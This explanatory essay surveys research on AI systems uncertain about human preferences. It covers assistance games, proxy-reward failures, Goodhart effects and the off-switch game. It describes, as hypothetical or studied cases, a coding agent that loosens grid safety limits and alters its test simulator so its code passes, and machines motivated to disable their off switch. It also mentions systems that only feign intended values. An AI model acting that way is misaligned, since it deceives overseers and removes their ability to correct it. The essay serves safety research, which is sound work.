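# Avoiding catastrophe with machines that are uncertain about human preferences

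## What it means for a machine to be uncertain about what people want

Any machine that acts on people's behalf needs some account of what they want, but nobody can write a complete one. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have mostly written an approximation and built machines that pursue it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, proposes a machine that is uncertain about what people want. It starts with a range of guesses, gives each a probability, and revises the probabilities as it observes what people do. Russell and his colleagues expect such a machine to defer to people, act cautiously, keep options open and ask for help. These are separate claims, and it is not obvious that any of them holds if the machine's picture of people stays somewhat wrong, as it likely will in any machine that gets built.

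### Fixed objectives and Russell's alternative

In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) calls the usual approach the standard model of AI. People define an objective and the machine works out how to achieve it. A route planner receives a goal and a cost function and searches for the path that minimises that function. A reinforcement learning system receives a reward function that scores what happens, and learns by trial and error which behaviour collects the most reward over time.

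A machine's results are only as good as its objective. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example in which a vacuum robot is rewarded for cleaning up dirt, so its best policy is to repeatedly dump the dirt out and clean it up again. In a weak machine this is a nuisance, since the owner can reset it and try again. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that once people can no longer interfere effectively with a machine, its purpose had better be right. Russell adds that a capable machine with a fixed objective may act in advance to stop people from interfering.

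His diagnosis is that the field copied the wrong definition. As he puts it in Science Focus' *How to make AI that works, for us*, a machine counts as intelligent if its actions serve *its* objectives, but what people need is a beneficial machine, whose actions serve *theirs*. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible* he turned this into three principles for the people who design AI systems. Rohin Shah, who summarised the book for the Alignment Newsletter, gives them in full. In paraphrase:

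1. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as far as possible.
2. At the start, the machine is uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

Russell uses "behaviour" broadly to include choices, commands, permissions, inaction, and the things and institutions people have built, so a fence around a garden is also evidence of what people want. He also wants the machine to give some probability, perhaps a tiny one, to every logically possible preference. The standard model is the special case in which designers can state the objective completely and correctly, so no uncertainty remains.

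### Preferences, utility and reward

For Russell, preferences rank "lotteries over complete futures". A lottery is a gamble that assigns a probability to each way the whole future might go. In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that if someone's ranking of gambles obeys a few conditions, a utility function represents it. One condition is transitivity, which requires that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The utility function gives every outcome a number, and the person prefers whichever gamble has the highest expected utility, which is the average of these numbers weighted by probability. An agent that always picks the action with the highest expected utility is an expected-value maximiser.

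The size of the numbers therefore matters as well as their order. Suppose someone rates a broken leg at −60, an afternoon's skiing at +3 and staying at home at 0. That person will go skiing only if a good afternoon is more than twenty times as likely as a broken leg.

The true reward is the function that scores outcomes as the person would, and the machine does not know it. A standard-model machine instead optimises a proxy reward, which somebody wrote down or a training process produced. The amount of dirt collected is a proxy for a clean floor, and approval ratings are another proxy. Developers commonly train AI systems on thumbs-up ratings and choices between two answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) point out in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* that these ratings tend to miss the later effects of what people approve.

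A machine with preference uncertainty holds a probability distribution over candidates for the true reward, rather than a single proxy. The distribution it starts with is its prior, and the one it holds after observing some behaviour is its posterior. To get the posterior using Bayes' rule, the machine multiplies each candidate's prior probability by the probability of the observed behaviour if that candidate were true, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. Calculating the probability of the behaviour requires a theory of how people act on their preferences, which is hard to get right. In Russell's example, a machine that assumes perfect play sees a chess player blunder and concludes that the player wanted to lose.

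*The Specification Trap* (2025) objects to the whole vocabulary of rewards and utility functions. It draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that some values are incommensurable, meaning that no common scale measures them. If he is right, the true reward does not exist. Russell's machine can be uncertain about *which* utility function a person has, but it cannot represent the possibility that the person has none. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that assigning a single number to each outcome presupposes completeness, the condition that a person can compare any two outcomes.

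This objection seems right as a point about definitions. It is probably less of a problem for the search for safety than for the search for the best outcome, because someone who cannot rank a career in music against one in medicine can usually still rank both above being crippled. The problem is most serious when the possible loss is something like a landscape or a language, which people may refuse to price at all.

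### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell, Russell and their co-authors gave the three principles a mathematical form, which they called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning and which most people now call the assistance game. Inverse reinforcement learning is the older technique of working backwards from behaviour to the reward that would explain it. On its own it has an awkward feature. A robot that watches someone in the morning can learn that the person wants coffee, and the aim is for the robot to help with the coffee, not to want some itself. The assistance game fixes the robot's aim as the person's reward from the outset. It consists of:

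- two players, a human and a robot, each with a set of available actions;
- a set of world states, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state from the current state and both players' actions;
- a set of possible preferences, each labelled by a parameter θ, and a reward function that scores states and actions given θ;
- a prior distribution over the starting state and θ, which both players know;
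- a discount factor between 0 and 1, which shrinks rewards that arrive later.

At the start of the game, θ, which represents the human's preferences, is drawn at random from the prior, and only the human sees it. In every round, both players observe the state, act, see what the other did, and receive the same reward. The solution is the pair of policies with the highest expected total reward. Economists study a similar relation between employer and employee, but unlike an employee, the robot has no interests of its own and differs from the human only in not knowing θ.

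Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example in which a person and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, with θ anywhere from 0 to 1. The person first makes two items, then the robot makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each, and the game ends. The robot starts with a prior that treats every θ as equally likely. Suppose it knows that the person makes two staples when θ is below 1/3, one of each item when θ is between 1/3 and 2/3, and two paperclips otherwise. If the robot sees the person make two staples, its posterior is uniform between 0 and 1/3, with a mean of 1/6. At that mean, 90 staples are worth 75 and 50 of each item are worth 50.

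So the robot makes staples, which is the right choice for every θ below 4/9. It still does not know θ, but the person loses nothing as a result. After seeing one of each, it would instead make the mixed batch, worth 50, even for a person with θ = 0.35, to whom 90 staples would have been worth 58.5.

The person can do better by considering how the robot will respond. At θ = 0.49, staples are slightly more valuable, and someone working alone would make two. A robot that expects people to act as if they were alone would infer only that θ is below one half and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, they lose 0.02, but the robot makes the mixed batch, worth 50. The shared payoff already rewards the person for teaching and the robot for learning, so neither behavior has to be programmed.

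Once the person has moved, the robot gets no further evidence, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that its best policy from then on is to maximise the average reward under its posterior. Russell makes the point more generally. If nothing can resolve a machine's uncertainty, it can average over the possible preferences and act like an ordinary machine with a fixed objective. His design therefore differs from the standard model only while the machine can still get information about preferences. Much of his argument depends on this, including his claim that an uncertain machine has a reason to let people switch it off.

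Sharing a person's goals does not guarantee that a machine can help achieve the best outcome. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a repeated game in which the person's preference may change from round to round. It measures "assistance regret", the shortfall in reward compared with the best pair of policies chosen in hindsight. The paper's algorithms approach 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of that ideal reward. The paper also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless RP = NP, an equality between two classes of computing problem that most computer scientists believe is false. This is a worst-case bound, and many actual games will go better, but it is a reason to plan for machines that satisfy preferences imperfectly.

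### Catastrophe and imperfect satisfaction

Imperfect satisfaction is an outcome that is worse than the best available one but tolerable and correctable, as for the person with too many paperclips. A catastrophe is far worse than leaving things as they were, and nobody can undo it. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, use the word more broadly to mean "any kind of irreparable harm", which includes serious medical errors as well as attacks on critical infrastructure.

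Irreversible mistakes require a different way of scoring a learner. Most learning theory adds up payoffs, so a learner may make any number of mistakes as long as its average improves. Plaut and colleagues instead treat each round's payoff as the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and multiply these chances to get the chance of avoiding it altogether. An agent that is 99% safe in every round has a high average payoff, but only a 37% chance of getting through a hundred rounds without catastrophe.

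Avoiding catastrophe is a stricter goal than performing well on average, but it can require less knowledge. A machine looking for the best of a hundred actions must compare them all, and when two are close, it must know exactly how the person weighs one thing against another. It can avoid catastrophe by taking one action it recognises as safe, even if it knows nothing about the other ninety-nine.

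Plaut and colleagues give a formal version of this. Their agent never observes a payoff. It can ask a mentor (a person or trusted policy) what to do, and it relies on the assumption that what the mentor does in one situation is nearly as good in a similar one. Because the algorithm doesn't use payoffs, its guarantee covers every payoff function that fits the assumption. Under further limits on the complexity of the mentor's policy, the agent becomes almost as safe as the mentor without ever learning what makes an outcome good or bad.

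The machine still needs a way to identify a safe action. Doing nothing is often safe, and Shah describes a robot staying idle until it learns how to be useful as "hardly a catastrophic outcome". But a surgical robot that stops halfway through an operation could harm the patient. Whether inaction is safe depends on the situation and on what people value in it, so the machine needs some knowledge of both, though less than an optimiser would need.

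### Knowing enough and acting well

Shah suggests that a machine's model of human preferences may not have to be completely right, because an uncertain machine accepts shutdown and people can then correct its mistakes. But he is not convinced that this is enough. One worry is that the machine knows too little, either because the true reward is missing from the candidates it considers or because evidence cannot change its beliefs. A separate worry is that it knows a fair amount but acts badly given what it does not know.

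Lazarski and Fernández Fisac give an example of the first. A person and a robot are building one of two shapes from blocks. At a certain point, shape A needs the next block at the side, while shape B can take it at the side or on top. The person wants A and places a block at the side. A robot that assumes people act as if they were alone raises its probability for A from b to at most 2b/(1 + b), because someone who wanted B would have made the same move half the time. If b was 0.3, that is 0.46, and the robot goes on to complete B. It would also have completed B if the person had placed the block on top. For any b below 1/3, no move by the person can get the robot to complete A, even though the robot gave A some probability from the start.

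The proposed remedy is a robot that treats a person's moves as signals about their goal. Someone who wanted B would do better to put the block on top, because that placement could only mean B. The robot can therefore infer from a block at the side that the person wants A. In games with this structure, the robot learns the goal in one step, provided its initial belief does not rule that goal out.

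Such improvements in inference do not settle the second worry. Two machines with identical posteriors can still behave differently, because one maximises the average score while the other refuses any action that carries more than a very small risk. In a made-up example, an agent runs a dam and has two options. "Keep" leaves the river as it is. "Divert" sends it down a new course and yields more water and power, but permanently destroys a valley. The agent assigns a probability of 0.5% to the possibility that the residents value the valley.

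| | Residents care only about water and power (99.5%) | Residents also value the valley (0.5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | 0 | 0 |
| Divert | +10 | −1000 |

An engineer who wrote down only the first column would have given the agent a proxy reward, but this agent has both columns. If it leaves the river where it is, the worst result is imperfect satisfaction, in which the residents miss a gain of 10 but can still divert the river next year. If it diverts the river and the second column is correct, the result is a catastrophe. The table doesn't show whether the 0.5% probability fairly reflects everything the residents have said and done or is left over from a carelessly chosen prior.

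## When an imperfect objective is disastrous and when it is only second best

If its proxy counted only water and power, the dam agent would divert the river even if the residents valued the valley and the true score of diverting the river was −1000. If they were only mildly fond of the valley and the true score was −2, the agent would still divert the river, leaving them 2 points worse off than if it had done nothing. The proxy and the action are the same in both cases, so the harm depends on how wrong the proxy is about that action.

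### Small errors on every outcome

Suppose the proxy reward P never differs from the true reward R by more than some number ε, on any outcome the machine could bring about. Call the person's best outcome b, and the outcome with the highest proxy score m. A machine that maximises the proxy picks m, and

R(m) ≥ P(m) − ε ≥ P(b) − ε ≥ R(b) − 2ε.

The outer steps hold because the proxy's error is at most ε. The middle step holds because m has the highest proxy score, so P(m) is at least P(b). The person therefore loses at most 2ε, and loses that much only if the proxy overrates m by ε and underrates b by ε. This bound holds for a machine of any ability. It also holds for gambles, because an average of errors no larger than ε is no larger than ε.

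If outcomes are worth between 0 and 100 and the proxy is always within 2 points of the true value, a machine that could have reached 100 delivers at least 96. It will choose an outcome worth 0 only if the best one available is worth 4 or less. So a machine can be safe with an imperfect objective if the error is small on every outcome it can bring about, and small compared with what is at stake.

An error that looks small can still be large compared with what is at stake. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent can reach a goal worth M, but after each visit it must spend a very long time in an ordinary state. The route to the goal includes a stepping stone that has no value in itself. The proxy is exactly right except that it gives a reward of M/20 for being on the stepping stone. An agent that stays there gets M/20 at every step, whereas one that keeps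 returning to the goal gets M so rarely that its average is far lower. The agent that maximises the proxy therefore stays on the stepping stone and achieves nothing. The 2ε bound still holds, but it permits a loss of M/10 per step, which is more than the best possible agent earns per step.

### Rare errors and strong optimisation

Developers can check a proxy only on a sample of outcomes, and a proxy that does very well on the sample can be badly wrong elsewhere. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that controls two railway switches, which together have four possible settings. People score three of the settings at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, in which two trains crash, at 0. A proxy that gives the first three the same scores but gives the crash 1.0 is right about three quarters of the settings, yet an agent that maximises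 it crashes the trains. With twenty switches there would be about a million settings, and a proxy could be right about all but one of them and still lead to a crash.

Cross and colleagues prove that if people regard no outcome as perfect, the only accuracy requirement that excludes every proxy that scores the worst outcome highest is one that allows no errors. When outcomes vary continuously, someone can build such a proxy by adding a spike to the true reward at the worst outcome. The spike can be tall enough to be the maximum and still thin enough to pass the test, however small an error the developers tolerate and however rarely they let the proxy exceed it.

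These are proofs that bad proxies exist. Cross and colleagues acknowledge that they can't estimate how often training would produce one, and that the proxy they construct isn't particularly natural.

More ordinary errors can still do harm, because a machine that maximises a proxy tends to choose plans that the proxy overrates. Suppose a machine chooses between one plan worth 60, which it scores correctly, and several plans worth 50, whose scores have random errors with a standard deviation of 5. With ten of the weaker plans, the highest score among them is typically about 58, and the machine usually chooses well. With a thousand, the highest is typically about 66, and the machine almost always chooses a weaker plan. The proxy is as accurate as before, but the machine has more chances to find a plan that the proxy overrates. Unusual plans make the problem worse, because a learned proxy is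 likely to make larger errors on plans that resemble few of its training examples.

This is one form of Goodhart's law, which the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern phrased as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) cites a program that learned to score highly in a racing game without completing the course. It also cites experiments by Leo Gao and colleagues, who trained language models against an imperfect reward and found that true performance started to fall once the models had moved too far from where they began.

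### Heavy-tailed errors

How much of the true reward remains after this selection depends on how often very large errors occur. Kwa and colleagues treat the proxy as the true reward plus an error, which can be light-tailed or heavy-tailed. Light-tailed errors, such as those that follow a bell curve, become rare at least exponentially fast with size. Heavy-tailed errors become rare more slowly, so a few enormous ones can dominate, as a few fortunes dominate the distribution of wealth.

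Suppose a response gets an extremely high proxy score. If the true reward and the error are independent and follow bell curves of the same width, each accounts for half of the score on average, so selecting for higher scores still improves the responses. If the errors are heavy-tailed and the true reward is not, the most likely explanation for the score is a huge error, and the response is probably no better than average. Kwa and colleagues prove that under these conditions, selecting for ever higher proxy scores ends with the same average true reward as not selecting at all.

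The name "catastrophic Goodhart" overstates this result. The machine ends up about where it started, so the effort is wasted but the loss is not irreparable. Heavy tails lead to catastrophe only if the outcomes the proxy overrates most are also terrible.

Developers who train a language model on human ratings usually penalise it for moving away from its earlier version, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Raising the probability of some kind of response from q to a much larger a adds roughly a × ln(a/q) to the divergence. Suppose that under the old model the chance of a proxy score above t is 1/t³, which is a heavy tail. A new model that scores above a million once in every thousand responses raises the average score by about 1,000 or more, with a divergence of about 0.03. One that scores above a billion once in every million responses raises the average by as much, with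 a divergence of about 0.00005. So the model can obtain a huge proxy reward with almost no penalty. If the chance of a score above t were e^−t instead, the divergence would be about 1,000 in both cases.

The penalty does work when errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward. Kwa and colleagues prove that the true reward then rises without limit as developers relax the penalty, provided there is no ceiling on how good a response can be. But independence is a strong assumption, and they show that light tails are not enough without it. In their example, graders score very good and very bad responses exactly but are erratic about mediocre ones. Mediocre responses then get the highest proxy scores, so the machine ends up producing responses no better than the top of the mediocre range.

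Kwa and colleagues also used two open reward models, the larger with 7 billion parameters, to score tens of thousands of text sequences, and the scores looked mostly light-tailed. They then searched for strings that the larger model would wrongly score highly. Replacing 1% of a chat model's responses with the best string they found would have raised the KL divergence by more than 13 and the average score by less than 0.03.

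That result is mildly reassuring about these two models, but they are small by current standards, and the search covered only a tiny share of the possible strings. It also doesn't explain why Gao and colleagues saw performance fall. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors are not independent of the true reward, so that whatever earns an undeserved high score also tends to make the response worse. Developers can remove heavy tails by capping the reward, but this creates other errors. For example, a stock-trading agent with capped rewards has no incentive to keep a large loss from becoming ruinous.

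### Objectives that leave something out

Some errors are predictable, because designers tend to leave out whatever is hard to measure. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who values several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, though the attributes compete for the same limited resources. The person gives a robot a proxy objective that includes only some of the attributes, and the robot increases the proxy as far as the resources permit. Whenever an omitted attribute is above its minimum, the robot can reduce it to get more of an attribute in the proxy. So if the robot ever settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum.

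The main example is a system that recommends content. People care about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the total value is the sum of the four. Because attention is limited, the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The designers reward revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure than well-being.

Suppose revenue and engagement start at 2 each and diversity and well-being at 6 each, for a total of 16. As the system pushes revenue and engagement up, the total rises at first and can reach 20, when all four are at 5. But nothing in the system's objective makes it stop there. It continues until revenue and engagement are at about 7.1 each and diversity and well-being are at 0, if that is as low as they can go. The total is then about 14.1, less than at the start.

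A drop from 16 to 14.1 is not a catastrophe. For the loss to grow without limit, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell need two conditions:

- Moving the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. This happens, for instance, when each further unit of an attribute brings less and less value for the resources it uses.
- At least one unmentioned attribute can fall far enough. The lower it can go, the worse the final state.

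If both conditions hold, every proxy that omits an attribute eventually makes the person worse off than at the start, whatever algorithm the robot uses. How bad this gets in practice depends on the omitted attribute's worst possible value. The least diverse feed possible is one video on repeat, which people could put up with until somebody fixed it, but the worst possible value for human health is death.

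Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. One is for the robot to leave unchanged every attribute that the proxy omits. If the proxy values the remaining attributes as the person does, any increase in the proxy then benefits the person. But the robot must avoid disturbing things that nobody has listed, a problem that penalties for side effects share.

The other remedy is for the person to revise the proxy at regular intervals. This doesn't help if the robot might wreck an unmentioned attribute for a negligible gain elsewhere, in which case the person's safest course is to switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient robot, which reduces an unmentioned attribute only to free resources for a rewarded one. The person can reward whichever attributes currently bring them the most value per unit of resource, and revise the list before the losses in unmentioned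 attributes outweigh the gains in rewarded ones. Every step is an improvement as long as the robot changes the world slowly compared with the time between revisions. If the robot also holds unmentioned attributes fixed, and the person always rewards the attributes that currently bring the most and the least value per unit of resource, the process converges on the best possible state.

With regular revision, the person doesn't have to write a complete list in advance, but they still have to notice what the robot is using up. Designers who left out community well-being because they couldn't measure it will also have trouble seeing it decline. Revision also fails if the robot can prevent it.

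A proxy can also include everything that matters but weigh it wrongly. Cross and colleagues examine this case in response to a 2026 review by Neth, who objected that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell had considered only proxies that leave something out. In their example, a restaurant agent's objective includes both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Under some weightings, the agent does best by serving as many meals as possible and sacrificing satisfaction entirely.

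The damage has a clearer limit here, though. When resources are limited, the agent always ends up at or near a state where it can't improve one attribute without reducing another, so the worst result is the worst state of that kind. If people could live with all of these states, wrong weights lead only to imperfect satisfaction. Cross and colleagues also find that the agent could reach the worst possible state only if the trade-offs were so unusual that, even there, nothing could improve without something else getting worse.

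### How much information a safe objective needs

Perhaps designers could at least supply enough information to rule out disaster. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) calculate a minimum for the amount of information needed. They consider a highly capable agent that knows its environment and pursues a fixed proxy, which scores outcomes, not the actions that led to them.

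Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe using two baselines. An agent with an uninformed policy knows nothing about the environment or what people want. A humanoid robot with such a policy falls over and lies there. The best expected result for such an agent is the "contemporary value", roughly the value of things as they are. An agent with an uninformed objective knows the environment perfectly but pursues something unrelated to what people want, and it may rearrange the whole world to get it. The best expected result for this agent is the "primordial value". They consider situations where the primordial value is close to zero, on a scale from −1 to 1, and far below the contemporary value. They set a safety threshold between the two values and count any performance below it as catastrophic. Such performance is much worse than leaving things as they were, but it need not be irreversible.

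Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. Its proxy objective rewards fewer outages and code that passes simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit, so the agent loosens the limits. It then alters the simulator so that the code still passes. The number of outages falls, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout rises. An incompetent agent could not have done this, because nobody would have accepted its code. Designers could patch this loophole, but Marklund and colleagues think there are too many others to list in advance.

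The calculation also needs a measure of attainability. The attainability of an outcome is the highest probability with which an agent that knows the environment could bring it about, averaged over the environments it might be in. Let p be the attainability of the most attainable outcome, V the safety threshold, and q the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the results behind it. To keep expected performance at or above the threshold, the proxy must carry at least this many bits of information about the true reward:

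(1/p) × [ V log₂(V/q) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − q)) ]

The part in square brackets reflects how many bits it takes to pick out one safe outcome. The proxy has to pick out many, because designers don't know which outcomes the agent will be able to reach. If each outcome is attainable in only one in a million cases, the proxy needs to pick out something like a million safe outcomes.

With V = 0.5 and q = 0.01, the bracket comes to 2.33 bits. With p at one in a million, the minimum is about 2.3 million bits, or 291 kilobytes, which is less than many photographs take up. A person who chooses between two answers supplies at most one bit, so it would take at least 2.3 million such choices, but that is not obviously out of reach. The result depends heavily on p and only weakly on q:

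| q | p | Minimum information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | one in a million | 291 kilobytes |
| 0.000001 | one in a million | 1.1 megabytes |
| 0.01 | one in a trillion | 291 gigabytes |
| 0.01 | one in a billion billion | 291,000 terabytes |

Marklund and colleagues suggest that the real requirement might be "millions or billions of terabytes", which would be prohibitive. They reason that an outcome is a complete record of everything the agent will observe, that describing one might take terabytes, and that the plan would need to list millions or billions of them. But picking out *a* safe outcome takes far fewer bits than describing one in full, unless safe outcomes are extremely rare. If one in a thousand is safe, ten bits are enough. For the bracket to reach a terabyte with V at 0.5, q would have to be about 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion.

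A small p is more plausible, since no agent can reproduce an exact record of terabytes of observations at will. However, the theorem also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so that learning how people feel about one outcome reveals nothing about any other. This assumption becomes less believable as the outcomes become more detailed. For example, two records of the energy grid may differ only in the timing of one log entry, and anyone content with one will be content with the other.

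Marklund and colleagues recognise this limitation and prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into groups. Every outcome in a group has the same reward, and the rewards of different groups are independent. The formula stays the same except that p becomes the attainability of a group. They argue that this might not help much, because if actions have predictable results, and the outcomes in a group are either all attainable or all unattainable, then a group is no more attainable than any of its members.

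The size of the minimum depends mostly on that assumption. If a group contains a million outcomes, each attainable in one case in a million independently of the others, the chance that at least one is attainable is about 63%. With the other numbers unchanged, the minimum then drops from 2.3 million bits to fewer than 4. Real groups probably lie between these extremes. For example, "the grid keeps running and nobody gets hurt" covers a vast number of detailed records, and a competent agent can usually bring about at least one of them. This doesn't prove that a safe proxy requires little information, since the formula gives only a minimum, but Marklund and colleagues have not established that it requires a prohibitive amount either.

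The theorem of Marklund and colleagues also covers only a proxy that designers fix before the agent learns about its environment. They expect an agent to do better if it keeps updating its objective from feedback, questions and observation, but they leave open when this would prevent catastrophe. They also prove that a suitably limited agent can improve on the contemporary value with very little information. So the theorem is a warning about capable machines of the standard model, and it doesn't settle what happens with a machine that remains uncertain about human preferences and keeps learning, as Russell proposes.

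### Is human value fragile?

The theorems don't specify which errors a real machine would make about people's preferences. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, argued in 2009 that leaving out even one human value could be disastrous. His essay *Value is Fragile*, on the Read the Sequences site, describes a mind with almost every human value except boredom, which spends the rest of time replaying one highly optimised experience. Another mind wants people's favourite feelings but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything real, so it feels that it has made discoveries or helped a friend when it hasn't. Yudkowsky claims that there is more than one value whose loss alone would leave a future with almost nothing of worth in it, but not that this is true of every value.

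Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, replies that removing a value entirely is not a small error. By the same reasoning, human faces would be fragile, because a face without a nose no longer looks like a face, yet programs that learn to generate faces from photographs don't leave out noses. Somebody writing down human values from memory might forget boredom, but a machine that learns values from a lot of data would more likely get each of them slightly wrong. Grace adds that people's values differ from one another, so putting a machine in charge might be no worse than putting another person in charge if the machine's values fell within the human range. She says she can't describe a slight difference in utility functions that would be catastrophic.

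Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model supports Yudkowsky on omissions, since their robot drives whatever the proxy leaves out to its minimum. The 2ε bound supports Grace on small errors, provided they are small everywhere. Her analogy to face generators gives her weaker support, because a face generator produces typical faces, whereas a maximiser looks for whatever scores highest, and the highest-scoring image may not look much like a face. The absence of strange faces in a sample is therefore little evidence about what a maximiser would find. Grace also allows that training might produce a system that only pretends to have the intended values and whose real values could be almost anything. Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, argue that existing work answers her objections, or that a slightly different version of the argument for risk avoids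 them.

Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, thinks a machine can avoid the worst outcomes with only a rough understanding of what people want. It needs to know that they don't want to be killed, lose everything they own, or lose their ability to get what they want. A machine could know all of this and still be wrong about whether someone prefers apples to oranges.

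This seems right about how much a machine needs to know. A rule against killing people covers a huge number of detailed outcomes, which is the kind of generalisation that Marklund and colleagues' first theorem excludes. But Christiano has in mind a machine that is trying to do what it thinks people want, whereas the energy-grid agent is trying to reduce a count of outages. It may loosen the safety limits even if it knows that people don't want a blackout.

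## Why an uncertain machine would let itself be switched off

The operators of the energy grid could still prevent a blackout if they noticed the loosened limits and switched the agent off in time. But the agent can't keep the number of outages down while it is off, so its objective gives it a reason to keep the operators away from the switch. As Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A machine has this reason whenever a shutdown would stop it from finishing its task, even if it has no instinct for survival.

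*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proves that a machine that pursues a person's preferences, but isn't sure what they are, can expect to do better by leaving that person in control of its off switch. The proof relies heavily on the person making good decisions about when to switch the machine off.

### The game

A robot has a plan that is worth U to a person. The person knows U, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot moves first and has three options:

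- It can act at once and bypass the person, for instance by disabling its off switch. The payoff is U.
- It can tell the person about the plan and wait. If the person lets it go ahead, the payoff is U. If the person switches it off, the payoff is 0.
- It can switch itself off, for a payoff of 0.

As in any assistance game, both players receive the same payoff. Setting the value of shutdown at 0 is only a choice of scale, so U measures how much better or worse the plan is than shutdown. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues intend the game to represent many kinds of oversight. At the extreme, the two players could be humanity and all its AI systems.

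The robot's incentive to wait, Δ, is the expected value of waiting minus the expected value of the better of the other two options.

### Why waiting is never worse

A rational person lets the plan go ahead whenever U is at least 0 and otherwise switches the robot off. Let G be the plan's expected gain, which is the average of U with every negative value replaced by 0. Let L be its expected loss, which is the average size of the negative values with every positive value replaced by 0. The robot's options then have these expected values:

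- Acting at once is worth G − L.
- Waiting is worth G, because the person blocks the plan whenever it would do harm.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.

Waiting therefore beats acting by L and beats switching off by G, so

Δ = min(G, L).

Neither G nor L can be negative, so Δ can't be either. Δ is positive if the robot gives some probability to the plan being good and some to its being bad.

In the dam example, keeping the river as it is corresponds to switching off. G is 99.5% of 10, or 9.95, and L is 0.5% of 1000, or 5. Acting at once is worth 4.95 and asking a reliable person is worth 9.95, so Δ = 5. An expected-value maximiser diverts the river if it has nobody to ask, but if it can consult the residents, it asks them first, even though it is 99.5% sure they will agree.

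Uncertainty gives a robot a reason to ask before acting only if the robot thinks its plan might be worse than shutdown. If shutdown is worth zero and the robot believes the plan is worth somewhere between 5 and 100, it gains nothing by asking, even though it may know very little about the person's preferences.

The incentive can also become very small without disappearing. Suppose the robot's belief about U follows a bell curve with a mean of 1. If the standard deviation is 2, the plan has a 31% chance of being harmful, and Δ is about 0.40. If the standard deviation is 0.5, the chance of harm is about 2% and Δ is about 0.004. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that, for bell curves in general, the incentive grows as the belief becomes more spread out and shrinks as its mean moves away from zero in either direction.

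A machine with a fixed objective is an extreme case because it is certain of U, so either G or L is zero. If the person is perfectly rational, Δ is also zero, and the machine has no reason to disable the switch or to protect it. If there is any chance that the person will choose wrongly, Δ becomes negative and the machine does better by bypassing the person.

### What the person's answer is worth

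Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their theorem to a standard result about information, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. If learning something involves no loss and leaves the available options unchanged, an expected-value maximiser that updates by Bayes' rule never expects to do worse by learning it before choosing, and sometimes expects to do better. In the off-switch game, the robot learns from the person's decision whether U is positive or negative, which is all it needs to know.

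This is why the person who controls the switch has to know what they want. Suppose a faulty circuit or lightning turns the robot off with some fixed probability independent of U. Waiting then yields the plan's average value if the robot stays on and 0 if it is turned off. A mixture of these two numbers can't be higher than the larger one, so the robot never gains by leaving itself exposed to the fault. If a coin toss decided whether the dam agent could go ahead, waiting would be worth 2.475, compared with 4.95 for acting at once.

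The robot in the game is therefore not always willing to be switched off. It would protect itself against lightning, and against a person who pressed the switch at random.

### When the person makes mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. Giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible, because the car is fairly sure what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of whether the car is doing it.

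To analyse less extreme cases, let π(U) be the probability that the person allows a plan worth U. For a rational person, π jumps from 0 to 1 at U = 0. For someone who makes mistakes, it rises gradually, so that errors are common when little is at stake and rare when a lot is. If the robot's belief is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

Δ = σ²E[π′] − |μ| Pr(correction).

A correction is any decision that overrules the robot's best guess. If μ is positive, this means switching off a robot that expects its plan to be good. If μ is negative, it means approving a plan that the robot expects to be bad. Pr(correction) is the robot's estimate of the probability of a correction, and |μ| is the average loss from a correction if corrections were unrelated to U. The second term is therefore the robot's expected loss from corrections in that case.

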